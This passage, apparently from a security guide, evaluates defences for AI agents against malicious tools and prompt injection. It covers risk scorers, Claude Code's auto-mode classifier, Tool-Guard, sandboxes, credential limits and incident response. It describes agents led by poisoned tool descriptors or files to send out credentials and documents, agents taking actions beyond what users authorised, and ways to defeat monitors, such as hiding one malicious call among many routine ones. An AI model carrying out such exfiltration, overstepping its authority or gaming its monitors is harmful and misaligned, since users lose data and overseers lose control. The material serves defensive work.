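Zhang and colleagues tested both policies on 450 calls involving indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They had excluded this type of attack from the training and validation data. The paper reports rates, and the counts below are calculated from them.

| Result on held-out attacks | Lenient policy | Strict policy |
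|---|---|---|
| Malicious calls caught | 34 of 216 (16%) | 112 of 216 (52%) |
| Harmless calls blocked | 0 of 234 (0%) | 79 of 234 (34%) |
| Harmless tasks completed | 208 of 234 (89%) | 120 of 234 (51%) |

Neither policy performs well enough to stop attacks on its own. The lenient policy let through five out of six malicious calls, and the strict one let through nearly half while preventing almost half of the harmless work. The lenient policy blocked nothing harmless but still left 26 tasks unfinished, presumably because it escalated calls in those tasks and the test had nobody to approve them.

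Both policies caught even less in a second test, which used attack types from the training data. The lenient policy caught 5 of 202 malicious calls. The strict one caught 48 but also blocked 15% of the harmless calls.

The scores were more useful for deciding what a person should look at first. A reviewer with time for only 45 of the 450 held-out calls would have found 25 of the 164 most dangerous ones by picking the highest scores, compared with about 16 by picking at random. On the familiar attacks, the same method found 9, compared with about 8 at random, and the static score alone did just as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend call scores for ranking and triage, as a supplement to static screening.

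### Who decided which calls were dangerous

The test calls come from SIA-Bench, a set of 3,000 calls that the researchers built themselves. They started with a pool of example calls and used templates and a language model to generate variants, keeping all variants of one example in the same part of the data. Each call is labelled allow, escalate or block.

The researchers also needed a numerical risk for each call. Independent ratings were not available, so they constructed one:

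```
target risk = 0.65 × label (allow 0, escalate 0.5, block 1)
            + 0.35 × score from a formula
```

The formula uses the type of attack, the context and the tool's permissions. STARS uses some of the same evidence, which would partly explain any good match between its scores and these targets. The researchers report a correlation above 0.99 between the targets and the labels, which is unsurprising because the labels make up most of each target. They also checked some cases by hand.

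All 450 calls in the held-out test belong to the prompt injection family, including the 234 labelled safe to allow. These safe calls are variants of attack scenarios rather than a sample of everyday work, so the rate of false blocks in an ordinary office could be quite different.

### What a score of 0.55 means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often harm occurs, so that, for example, about 30% of the calls scored 0.3 turn out to be harmful. Calibration lets an organisation set a blocking threshold based on how bad it would be to block a harmless call or allow a harmful one.

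Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assigned such costs to decisions about a coding agent. Allowing an action that the software should have blocked costs 50, while sending either a safe action or one of these dangerous actions to a person costs 1. If *p* is the probability that an action is dangerous, the expected costs are:

```
Allow:     50 × p
Escalate:  1

Escalate when 50 × p > 1, so when p > 0.02
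```

With these costs, a 2% chance of disaster is enough to justify asking someone to review the call. If a miss cost only ten times as much as a review, the threshold would be 10%. Choosing the costs is the hard part, but a manager can discuss them, unlike a bare threshold of 0.60.

This calculation does not work with a STARS score, because a score of 0.55 does not mean a 55% chance of harm. Rescaling shows only where a call falls within the usual range, and the researchers say their targets are not probabilities of a successful attack. On the held-out attacks, a call's score differed from its target risk by a weighted average of about 0.38 under both policies. The calibration error was smaller, at about 0.10 for the lenient policy and 0.17 for the strict one. It compares averages for groups of calls with similar scores, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out within a group.

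Even with sensible penalties for wrong decisions, the scorer may be too weak to decide much by itself. Turan collected 125 deliberately difficult actions and scored each from 0 to 100 using simple rules or a language model. Catching every unsafe action meant escalating nearly all the safe ones too, and the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. A stronger model could safely allow only a few more actions. The test set was small, and one person decided the correct answers.

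People may also reasonably disagree about those answers. Turan asked a language model to label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. The reviewers were simulated, but the result is plausible, since a start-up and a bank would probably set different limits for the same agent.

### Adding signals or taking the largest

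A weighted sum can hide a single strong warning. Suppose the taint signal in STARS, which indicates that untrusted data is flowing into a dangerous operation, is at its maximum and the other four signals are at zero. With the gate fully open, the call score is only about 0.045. After rescaling, this adds 0.06 to the combined score under the lenient weights and 0.09 under the strict ones, so the warning would hardly affect the decision.

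*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system for financial agents that uses the highest of several risk scores instead. It scores each proposed call on five points: the tool's permissions, dangerous argument values, unusual arguments, worrying facts in earlier results and a suspicious order of calls. It also scores the user's messages. If one of the five scores is 0.85 and all the others are zero, the result is 0.85, whereas a simple average of the five would be 0.17.

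When only the largest signal counts, one mistaken signal can raise a false alarm. Five moderate warnings also count no more than one. FinHarness partly corrects for this by adding up the scores of the last five steps. In the paper's example, every step of an attempted fraud scores 0.22, which looks safe. The total is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after five, which is above the threshold of 1.0.

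FinHarness always uses a language model to judge whether a call is safe. If the total crosses this threshold, it uses a stronger model instead of a cheap one, but does not automatically block the call. FinHarness blocks the call if the model rates it unsafe. If the verdict is uncertain, it passes the warning signs to the agent, which can refuse, change its plan, ask a person or carry on.

Jia and colleagues tested FinHarness on 107 attacks and 107 harmless cases. Without it, 38.3% of the attacks succeeded and the agent approved 41.1% of the harmless requests. With it, the figures were 15.0% and 39.3%. Using the stronger judge every time reduced successful attacks to 8.4%, but took 646 calls to that judge instead of 138. The agent and both judges were versions of GPT-4o, now an old model. The agent approved few harmless requests even without any protection, which suggests that it struggled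 with the work.

The running total did not separate attacks from harmless cases, sending 19.8% of the steps in attacks and 20.3% of the steps in harmless cases to the stronger judge. The improvement probably came from the judges and from the warnings passed to the agent. The total may still be useful for limiting how often an expensive check runs, but these results do not support using it to block calls.

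Another option is to give the judge the history of calls, not just a total. In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model assess each call by a scientific agent together with all the earlier ones. The model caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that a check on single steps had missed.

### Error rates of seven methods

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) gives an entire task one risk budget. Before each step, its system, TAS, generates 200 possible outputs, estimates the risk of each and focuses on the worst 5%. If their risk exceeds what remains of the budget, TAS rejects the step and the agent tries something else. A risky early step therefore leaves less of the budget for later ones. With the sampling and scoring, the agent uses 2.34 times as much computation in total as an unprotected one.

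The researchers compared TAS with five other defences and an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. The agent ran on GPT-4o. The paper reports these false positive and false negative rates:

| Method | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| TAS | 36.68% | 3.93% |
| Sentinel | 89.81% | 4.96% |
| GuardAgent | 65.07% | 5.04% |
| Firewalls | 47.21% | 12.74% |
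| DRIFT | 69.40% | 15.81% |
| Progent | 37.28% | 46.51% |
| No defence | 43.26% | 47.51% |

TAS has the lowest rate in both columns, but the "false positive" column counts every unfinished task, including those that GPT-4o failed through its own mistakes. Each figure in it equals 100% minus the share of tasks completed, which the paper reports elsewhere. An agent with no defence flags nothing, so its false positive rate should be zero, yet the table gives 43.26%. TAS left fewer tasks unfinished than the unprotected agent did, so its true rate of false alarms could be well below the listed 36.68%. The second column matches the attack success rate.

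TAS had much less to prevent when the agent used the newer GPT-5.2. Only 6.78% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and 1.36% against TAS, while both completed about 76% of tasks.

### Why most alarms can be false

Malicious calls, like poisoned tools in a registry, are presumably much rarer in practice than in tests, so false alarms can easily outnumber true ones.

Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 calls are malicious. A scorer with the 3.93% false negative rate that Pan and colleagues report for TAS would catch about 9.6 of them. With a false positive rate of 36.68%, it would also flag about 363 of the 990 harmless calls. A reviewer would receive about 373 alarms, of which about one in 39 would be real. Because of the problem with the first column, this example illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict how TAS would perform.

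Claude Code's auto mode, which is already in use, replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier that decides whether to block a call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. It reports that, on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data.

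The table applies these rates and the strict STARS policy's rates to the same 1,000 calls. For auto mode, it uses the miss rates for the 52 real actions.

| Scorer | Malicious calls caught, out of 10 | Harmless calls flagged, out of 990 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAS, at the published rates | 9.6 | 363 | 3% |
| STARS, strict policy | 5.2 | At least 334 | Under 2% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 9.3 | 84 | 10% |
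| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | 4 | 68% |

The second stage removes 80 false alarms but lets through one malicious call in ten. That trade-off is worthwhile if people have to read the alarms, but the result depends on how common attacks are. If only one call in 10,000 is malicious, auto mode will raise about 40 false alarms and will usually catch the real one.

A false negative rate also depends on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks that led to 253 actions. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Some of these were edits to files within the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The classifier missed about 70% of the unauthorised actions it did judge, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own sample. In most of the misses Anthropic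 examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Ambiguous instructions make that mistake more likely.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research has since attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. An organisation comparing scorers should run them all on the same calls, preferably its own, because rates from different tests are not comparable.

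### How much a tired reviewer catches

Escalating a call to a person helps only if they read the request. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

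The company ran this study itself, and the results supported a change it was making to its product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. But real users do not appear to be much more careful, since they approve 97% of the requests Claude Code shows them. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, but together with the study it suggests that a person who sees hundreds of requests is a weak safeguard.

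Sending more calls to a reviewer could even make the system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action is 100% for the first 25 requests, then falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the software escalated all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of the actions.

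The rate of decline is assumed rather than measured, so these percentages are not a sound basis for choosing settings. The general pattern is credible, though, and an attacker could exploit it by surrounding one malicious action with many routine ones. Escalating fewer routine actions leaves the reviewer more attentive when the malicious one arrives.

One way to reduce the number of requests is to stop asking about a kind of action after a person has approved it several times. Taneja and Weber show that the common rule of ten clean approvals is weak. If the true failure rate were 25.9%, ten actions in a row would still go well about 5% of the time:

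```
(1 − 0.259)^10 ≈ 0.05
```

Ten successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of one in four with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 consecutive successes. Approvals are also useful evidence only if the person giving them was paying attention and the tool's author hasn't changed it since.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the software does next. When auto mode blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to do the task. It escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A wrong block then means one retry, which makes a stricter threshold more tolerable.

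The choice of when to block made a large difference in Jia and colleagues' tests of LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail. In the attack cases, the guardrail never blocked anything. Its strongest response was to ask for a human, but the test had none. When the researchers treated that response as advice to the agent, 40.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent approved 50.5% of harmless requests. When they recalculated the results from the same logs, treating the response as a block, the figures fell to 5.6% and 26.2%. An organisation should therefore decide in advance what happens to an escalated call if nobody answers.

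### Scorers that read an attacker's text

If a language model does the scoring, text that misleads the agent may also mislead the scorer. The judge in FinHarness has access to results from earlier steps, which may include text that an attacker wrote. The scorer in TAS takes the tool's name, its arguments and the context of the task as input. A malicious tool developer chooses the name and may influence the arguments and context.

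To test the effect of scoring errors, Pan and colleagues changed 10% of the scores at random. The average attack success rate rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%, though the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.63% to 59.37%. This suggests that occasional random errors do little to help attacks, but it is weak evidence about errors caused by attackers, who would not pick their targets at random.

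In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes tool results, because they may contain an attacker's instructions, and the agent's own explanations, because a misled agent might argue convincingly for a bad action. If a file leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier does not receive the file's contents, but it can detect that the user did not ask for this. Adding the removed text made the classifier worse at detecting actions that went too far.

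The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. It also can't use the provenance and taint signals in STARS. A scorer could keep some of that information safely by receiving a label, such as "from an outside web page", instead of the page's text.

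Removing tool results does not protect the agent, which still has to read them. Auto mode therefore scans the results separately and adds a warning when they appear to contain an attack. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to mislead three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, the company's attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models.

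Taneja and Weber go further and keep language models out of the decision. Their gate reads only the command that the agent tries to run and assigns it to one of 33 classes by its likely effect, choosing the most serious if several match. The gate never receives the skill's documentation, so a claim there that a command is safe cannot affect the decision. In a test with 53 skills that a registry had passed as clean, the agent attempted a restricted action in 23, and the gate stopped all 23.

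The gate has a different weakness. It recognises commands by their form, and in the researchers' own benchmark it caught only about half of the dangerous commands when they were written in other ways. Taneja and Weber, whose company develops the gate, caution against relying on it to stop an attacker who knows its rules. It also can't assess whether an ordinary command serves the user's purpose, which is what a model is used to judge.

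### Keeping some decisions away from the score

Some actions should not depend on a score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixed rules for limits that an organisation will never relax, such as a ban on sending personal data to an outside address without explicit approval. The score then determines only whether a permitted action needs extra approval or closer logging. A low score therefore cannot override a rule, and scoring mistakes do less damage.

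*NEXUS* (2026) uses a score in a similarly limited way. Its rules do most of the detecting, and when exactly one critical rule applies, a calibrated score determines whether to block the plan or ask the user. This improved the choice of response by 27.3 percentage points in a test on artificial cases. *NEXUS* detected unsafe plans equally well with a blocking threshold of 0.30 or 0.75.

*RATION* (2026) tracks several quantities separately, such as the number of calls to a tool or the total amount across those calls, instead of using a single score. It blocks any call that breaks a fixed limit. If a call exceeds a softer threshold, it holds the call, sends the agent an explanation, and then raises the threshold by half. This prevents the same warning from interrupting the agent repeatedly, but after three warnings the threshold is about 3.4 times its original level. Any quantity that could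 lead to serious harm in that range therefore needs a fixed limit too.

For the remaining decisions, an organisation can run the scorer on its own agents for a few weeks without letting it block anything. Counting the alarms at several thresholds would show how many a reviewer would have to read each day. The organisation may not know which calls were malicious, so it would also need to add test attacks of its own to estimate how many the scorer misses.

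## Limiting the damage when an approved tool is malicious

A malicious tool can pass every check described so far if its author hides the harmful code well, or if a remote operator changes the code without changing the descriptor. An organisation can still limit the harm by restricting what the tool can reach and where data can go, and by requiring a person's consent for certain actions. The table applies five such controls to the fake cryptocurrency servers, postmark-mcp and Microsoft's invoice scenario.

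| Control | Fake cryptocurrency servers (code attacks at start-up) | postmark-mcp (code copies each email) | Invoice scenario (descriptor makes the agent send too much) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Limit what a thief can do with stolen keys | No effect | Limit how many invoices the agent can read |
| Sandbox | Blocks access to files outside it | No effect | No effect |
| Restricted outbound connections | Block unapproved addresses | No effect | No effect |
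| Inspection of data in tool calls | No effect | No effect | Can block the summary |
| Human approval of calls | No effect | No effect | Works if the person notices the summary |

None of the five would have stopped postmark-mcp, because the tool had to send email through Postmark and stole messages the same way, by adding an extra recipient. That recipient appeared only in the server's request to Postmark. To detect it, a company would have had to filter that connection or compare the agent's log with Postmark's record of recipients.

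### Narrow credentials

A tool that uses an outside service usually needs a token, a string of characters that the service accepts as proof of permission. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends short-lived tokens with only the permissions the job requires. Someone who steals a short-lived, read-only token can read some data, but only briefly, and cannot change anything.

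Broad permissions can increase the damage a malicious tool does. According to the NSA, users of GitHub's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server gave it blanket access to act for them, which allowed malicious tools to read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. A token limited to one repository would have protected the others. MCP's security guidance suggests starting with minimal permissions and requesting more only when an operation first needs them. It also says broad tokens are harder to revoke, because revoking one interrupts everything that depends on it.

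Giving a tool a narrow token does little to limit the damage if the tool can read the keys of all the others. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes a Claude Desktop configuration file that any program or user on the machine could read, along with any plain-text keys in it. A safer design keeps credentials out of the tool's reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, leaves the user's credentials in the computer's keychain. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that receives only a limited token for that session, and revoking this token does not affect the user's own.

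### A sandbox for local servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives each MCP server a list of permissions for files, network addresses and secrets, modelled on Android app permissions. It then runs the server in an environment that blocks access to anything not on the list. In one example, a maps server's code replaces Google's address with an attacker's. If the server has permission to contact only Google's address, the connection to the attacker's address fails.

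The researchers ran several malicious servers this way and blocked most of the threats, with an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds and no changes to the servers. They also generated permission lists automatically from source code and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Based on the replies, 80.9% of the lists were correct as written. Automatic generation saves work with non-malicious servers, but a list generated from malicious code could include the permissions the attack needs, so a reviewer should compare each list with the tool's purpose.

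*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends making files read-only except in named folders, and limiting processor, memory and disk use. File and network restrictions are both necessary. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a misled agent could send out sensitive files, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The Coalition for Secure AI cautions against relying on ordinary containers, which package and separate programs, as a strong security boundary. It suggests adding stronger isolation, such as gVisor or Kata Containers.

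Sandboxing is the main protection against malicious code that runs when a server starts, but only if the sandbox is in place before then. It also limits what an attacker can reach by exploiting flaws in tools that aren't malicious. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) cites an analysis by Equixly, a security testing company, in which 43% of MCP servers had flaws that could let an attacker run commands.

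An administrator should check whether an agent's sandbox includes its tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, and MCP servers run directly on the user's machine unless the user isolates the whole program. Claude Cowork originally ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine, but Anthropic moved them out because some needed to work with other programs on the computer and because servers inside were harder to audit. Administrators now decide which local servers to allow, and a malicious server they approve runs outside the virtual machine.

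Isolation can also hide an attack from defenders. Security software on the host computer cannot inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

A sandbox on the user's machine does not restrict a remote server or remove malicious text from a tool's descriptor. Bühler and colleagues exclude attacks that affect only the model's reasoning and acknowledge that access control cannot prevent a server from misusing permissions it legitimately has.

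### Outbound connections and the data they carry

The NSA recommends sending outgoing connections through a filtering proxy, a program that allows only specified addresses and methods. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeated attempts. The model's defences had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. A proxy would have blocked the connection whatever the model did, and would also have blocked it if the instruction had come from a tool descriptor.

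But an approved address can also receive stolen data. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, and an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to someone else's account there. The proxy allowed this because it checked only the destination. Anthropic added a check that each request carries the session's own token. Its engineers now treat approving an address as permission to use every function available there.

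A gateway can instead inspect the data itself. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes filters that stop secrets from reaching tools, and a similar rule could block thirty invoices in a request about one supplier. Such filters probably work better on private keys and card numbers, which have recognisable formats, than on a confidential plan in ordinary prose. They also cannot control what a remote operator does with data the tool legitimately needs.

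### Approval for a few important actions

Human approval of a tool call is most useful when a poisoned descriptor has changed something the reviewer can recognise, such as the recipient of a payment, so the approval window must show the call's full arguments. Only actions with serious consequences should require approval, because reviewers catch less as the number of requests grows.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends locking the confirmation setting so that ordinary users cannot turn it off. It also suggests that servers ask for confirmation themselves, but a malicious server can skip that step.

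Requiring approval for tool calls cannot stop code that runs before the approval step, as in the case Apiiro reported. Claude Code had a similar problem between mid-2025 and January 2026. Researchers reported three vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In one, settings in a downloaded project could run a command before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

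### How Tool-Guard separates tools

Tool-Guard is a defence against descriptors that influence calls to other tools. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, designed it to block a suspicious call and then let the agent continue its work without the text that may have caused the call. All tools start on one list, and the software works as follows:

1. The model proposes a call, which Tool-Guard holds back.
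2. A language model makes two checks. The alignment check asks whether the tool could help with the user's task, given the steps so far. The suspicion check asks whether the arguments come from the user's request or earlier results.
3. If the call passes both checks, it runs. If it fails either one, Tool-Guard moves the tool in that call to a second list.
4. The model plans the step again, once for each list. Each time, it receives only the descriptors on that list, and it can answer that no tool is suitable.
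5. If only one list produces a call, Tool-Guard checks that call. If both do, it picks one by a fixed rule or at random. It allows at most three attempts at the same call.

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to transfer money between two accounts. The poisoned descriptor of an unrelated backup tool leads the agent to propose first emailing the account details to a stranger. The stranger's address is not in the request or any earlier result, so the call fails the suspicion check, and Tool-Guard moves the email tool to the second list. When the model plans again, it sees the poisoned text only when working from the first list, which no longer contains the email tool. The agent can then carry on with the transfer.

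The email tool was harmless and remains available for later steps. Tool-Guard can also separate whole MCP servers instead of single tools, which makes sense when one attacker controls every descriptor on a server.

### Tool-Guard's results and limits

The researchers tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, using 97 tasks and 76 tools for banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. They poisoned about 40% of the tools in each area, choosing ones the agent rarely used. The table shows results with and without Tool-Guard.

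| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3% → 2.1% | 76.3% → 72.2% | 54.6% → 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% → 1.0% | 64.9% → 68.0% | 59.8% → 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% → 1.0% | 69.1% → 78.4% | 57.7% → 50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% → 0% | 60.8% → 62.9% | 27.8% → 37.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% → 1.0% | 69.1% → 69.1% | 72.2% → 67.0% |

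With GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 42 of the 97 tasks to two. The loss of four completed tasks is too small to mean much, because the completion rate with Tool-Guard had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points over five runs. A filter that removed tools unrelated to the task reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o less, from 42.3% to 10.3%.

The researchers also tested five OpenAI models on ASB (Agent Security Bench), which has ten scenarios and more than 400 tools. They describe the remaining attack success rate as negligible and say most models completed about as many tasks as before. All the models in both tests are now old.

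The two checks block most of the attacks, and the separation helps the agent complete its tasks. With the checks but without the separation, the attack success rate against GPT-4o stayed at 2.1%, but the agent completed only 55.7% of tasks without an attack and 26.8% under attack.

With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The benchmark total rose from 0.84 million to 1.22 million without attacks, and from 1.61 million to 2.24 million with them. The delay may matter more to users, because tasks took about 3.7 times as long. Without an attack, an average banking task took 15 seconds instead of 4.

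The paper attributes some failures to the checking model, which confused legitimate tasks with similar attacks. One failed task, summarising an article from a chat channel and sending it to a colleague, resembled the test attack of posting messages to a leak channel. The paper also assumes that attackers change only the tools' descriptions, not their code, so its results don't cover malicious code.

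The alignment check's prompt includes the description of the tool it is judging, so the check reads a poisoned description whenever the proposed call uses the poisoned tool. Shi and colleagues argue that poisoned descriptions cannot mislead the checks because the checks never receive them, but this is true only when the call uses a different tool. This weakness had little effect in a harder test that poisoned frequently used tools, where the attack success rate with Tool-Guard stayed in the low single digits.

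The invoice scenario would be a harder case. The malicious instructions were in the description of the same tool that received the invoices, so moving that tool to another list would move the instructions with it. Also, the summary came from an earlier database result, which the suspicion check normally accepts as a legitimate source.

Developers who adopt the method should make sure that the two planning requests are separate. The paper describes two isolated requests, but the prompt in its appendix gives the model both lists at once and tells it to choose from one, so the model can still read the poisoned text.

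### Microsoft's controls for actions and sequences

Microsoft's June 2026 guidance recommends three controls, using its own products, to guard individual actions in the invoice scenario. Purview, Microsoft's data protection software, can inspect the arguments of a tool call and block sensitive data. Copilot Studio can require a person to approve high-impact actions, such as sharing data externally or changing an account. Each agent should have its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing access, so that administrators can set conditions on what the agent may use.

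Other controls detect suspicious activity. Sentinel, which collects security logs, can compare records from MCP servers with the agent's behaviour and flag unusual sequences of events. Defender for Cloud Apps reports when an agent starts contacting a new outside address. Microsoft also advises recording an agent's normal behaviour, so that unusual database queries or larger than normal arguments trigger an alert.

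In the invoice scenario, Purview's inspection and an alert about the unusually large argument would probably be the most useful of these controls. An alert for new addresses might not fire, because the agent sent the data to a server it already used, and that server passed it on. Comparing logs requires accurate records, which a malicious operator has no reason to supply, so the organisation needs logs from its own host or gateway. Microsoft does not report tests of how often these controls would catch such an attack.

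Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, because a theft may leave only authorised calls in the log. Comparing events afterwards can still reveal the theft, but often too late to prevent it.

### What to record before an incident

An investigator needs to know what the agent read, what it did and what the tool could reach. But most MCP deployments do not keep the model's context after a session ends, according to Practical DevSecOps, a security training company. If nobody logged the content of the tools' responses, the investigator may never find the text that misled the agent.

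An organisation should therefore record:

- each tool call, with its time, full arguments, result, and the user or token behind it
- the prompt that led to the call and the exact descriptors the model received
- the installed version of each server and its dependencies, with their hashes
- outbound connections and changes to the agent's configuration
- who uses each server, who is responsible for it, and which accounts and permissions it has

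The NSA suggests logging hashes of results where possible, but an investigator also needs the results themselves. Full logs can contain passwords and personal data. Red Hat recommends removing sensitive information from them, and access to the rest should be limited. The logs also need to be stored where neither the agent nor its tools can change them.

Doppler (2026), which sells software for managing credentials, recommends mapping which services each server connects to and what each credential permits. The map can reveal excessive permissions before an attack and show responders what to revoke during one.

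### Responding to a malicious tool

The order of the response matters, because replacing a password on an infected machine may simply give the attacker the new one.

1. **Disconnect the tool.** Block it centrally and stop every running copy. If its code ran outside a sandbox, take the machine off the network too, because deleting the server may leave other malware behind. In Apiiro's test, The Hacker News reports, the fake cryptocurrency server installed a separate program disguised as part of Microsoft's Edge browser.

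2. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the logs, the agent's conversation, the descriptor version the model received and the installed code before cleaning anything up. The original may disappear, as postmark-mcp did from npm. Keep the malicious text away from other agents. When Anthropic's staff shared the prompt from their February exercise on Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack.

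3. **Revoke every credential the tool could reach.** For a local server without a sandbox, this includes other tools' keys and any credentials available to the user's account. Revoke them at the services that issued them, working from a clean machine, because uninstalling a server does not necessarily cancel its tokens. One missed key can be enough. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes attackers who used an unrevoked key for LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models. They stole GitHub tokens and published a malicious package that stole more credentials.

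4. **Check persistent configuration.** Look for new MCP servers, altered permission rules, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed Claude Code session with access to its configuration files can add any of these, and that they may run outside the sandbox next time. Check saved memory, scheduled tasks and instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` as well, since an agent may reload malicious text from them. If malicious code ran without a sandbox, rebuilding the machine is safer than trying to find every change.

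5. **Find other users of the tool.** Search the inventory for the same package, descriptor fingerprint or web address, and scan for servers that nobody registered. Repeat the earlier steps wherever the tool ran. Use the logs to work out whose data it received, tell the people affected, and report the tool to its registry and, if an attacker hijacked it, to its real maintainer.

6. **Review the tool before reinstating it.** If the author was malicious, remove it permanently. If an attacker hijacked an honest project, wait until the maintainer has regained control and explained what happened, then inspect the new version as if it were a new tool. Test it with fake data in an isolated environment and give it new credentials with narrower permissions. Before anyone uses it again, find out which check missed the attack and fix that check.
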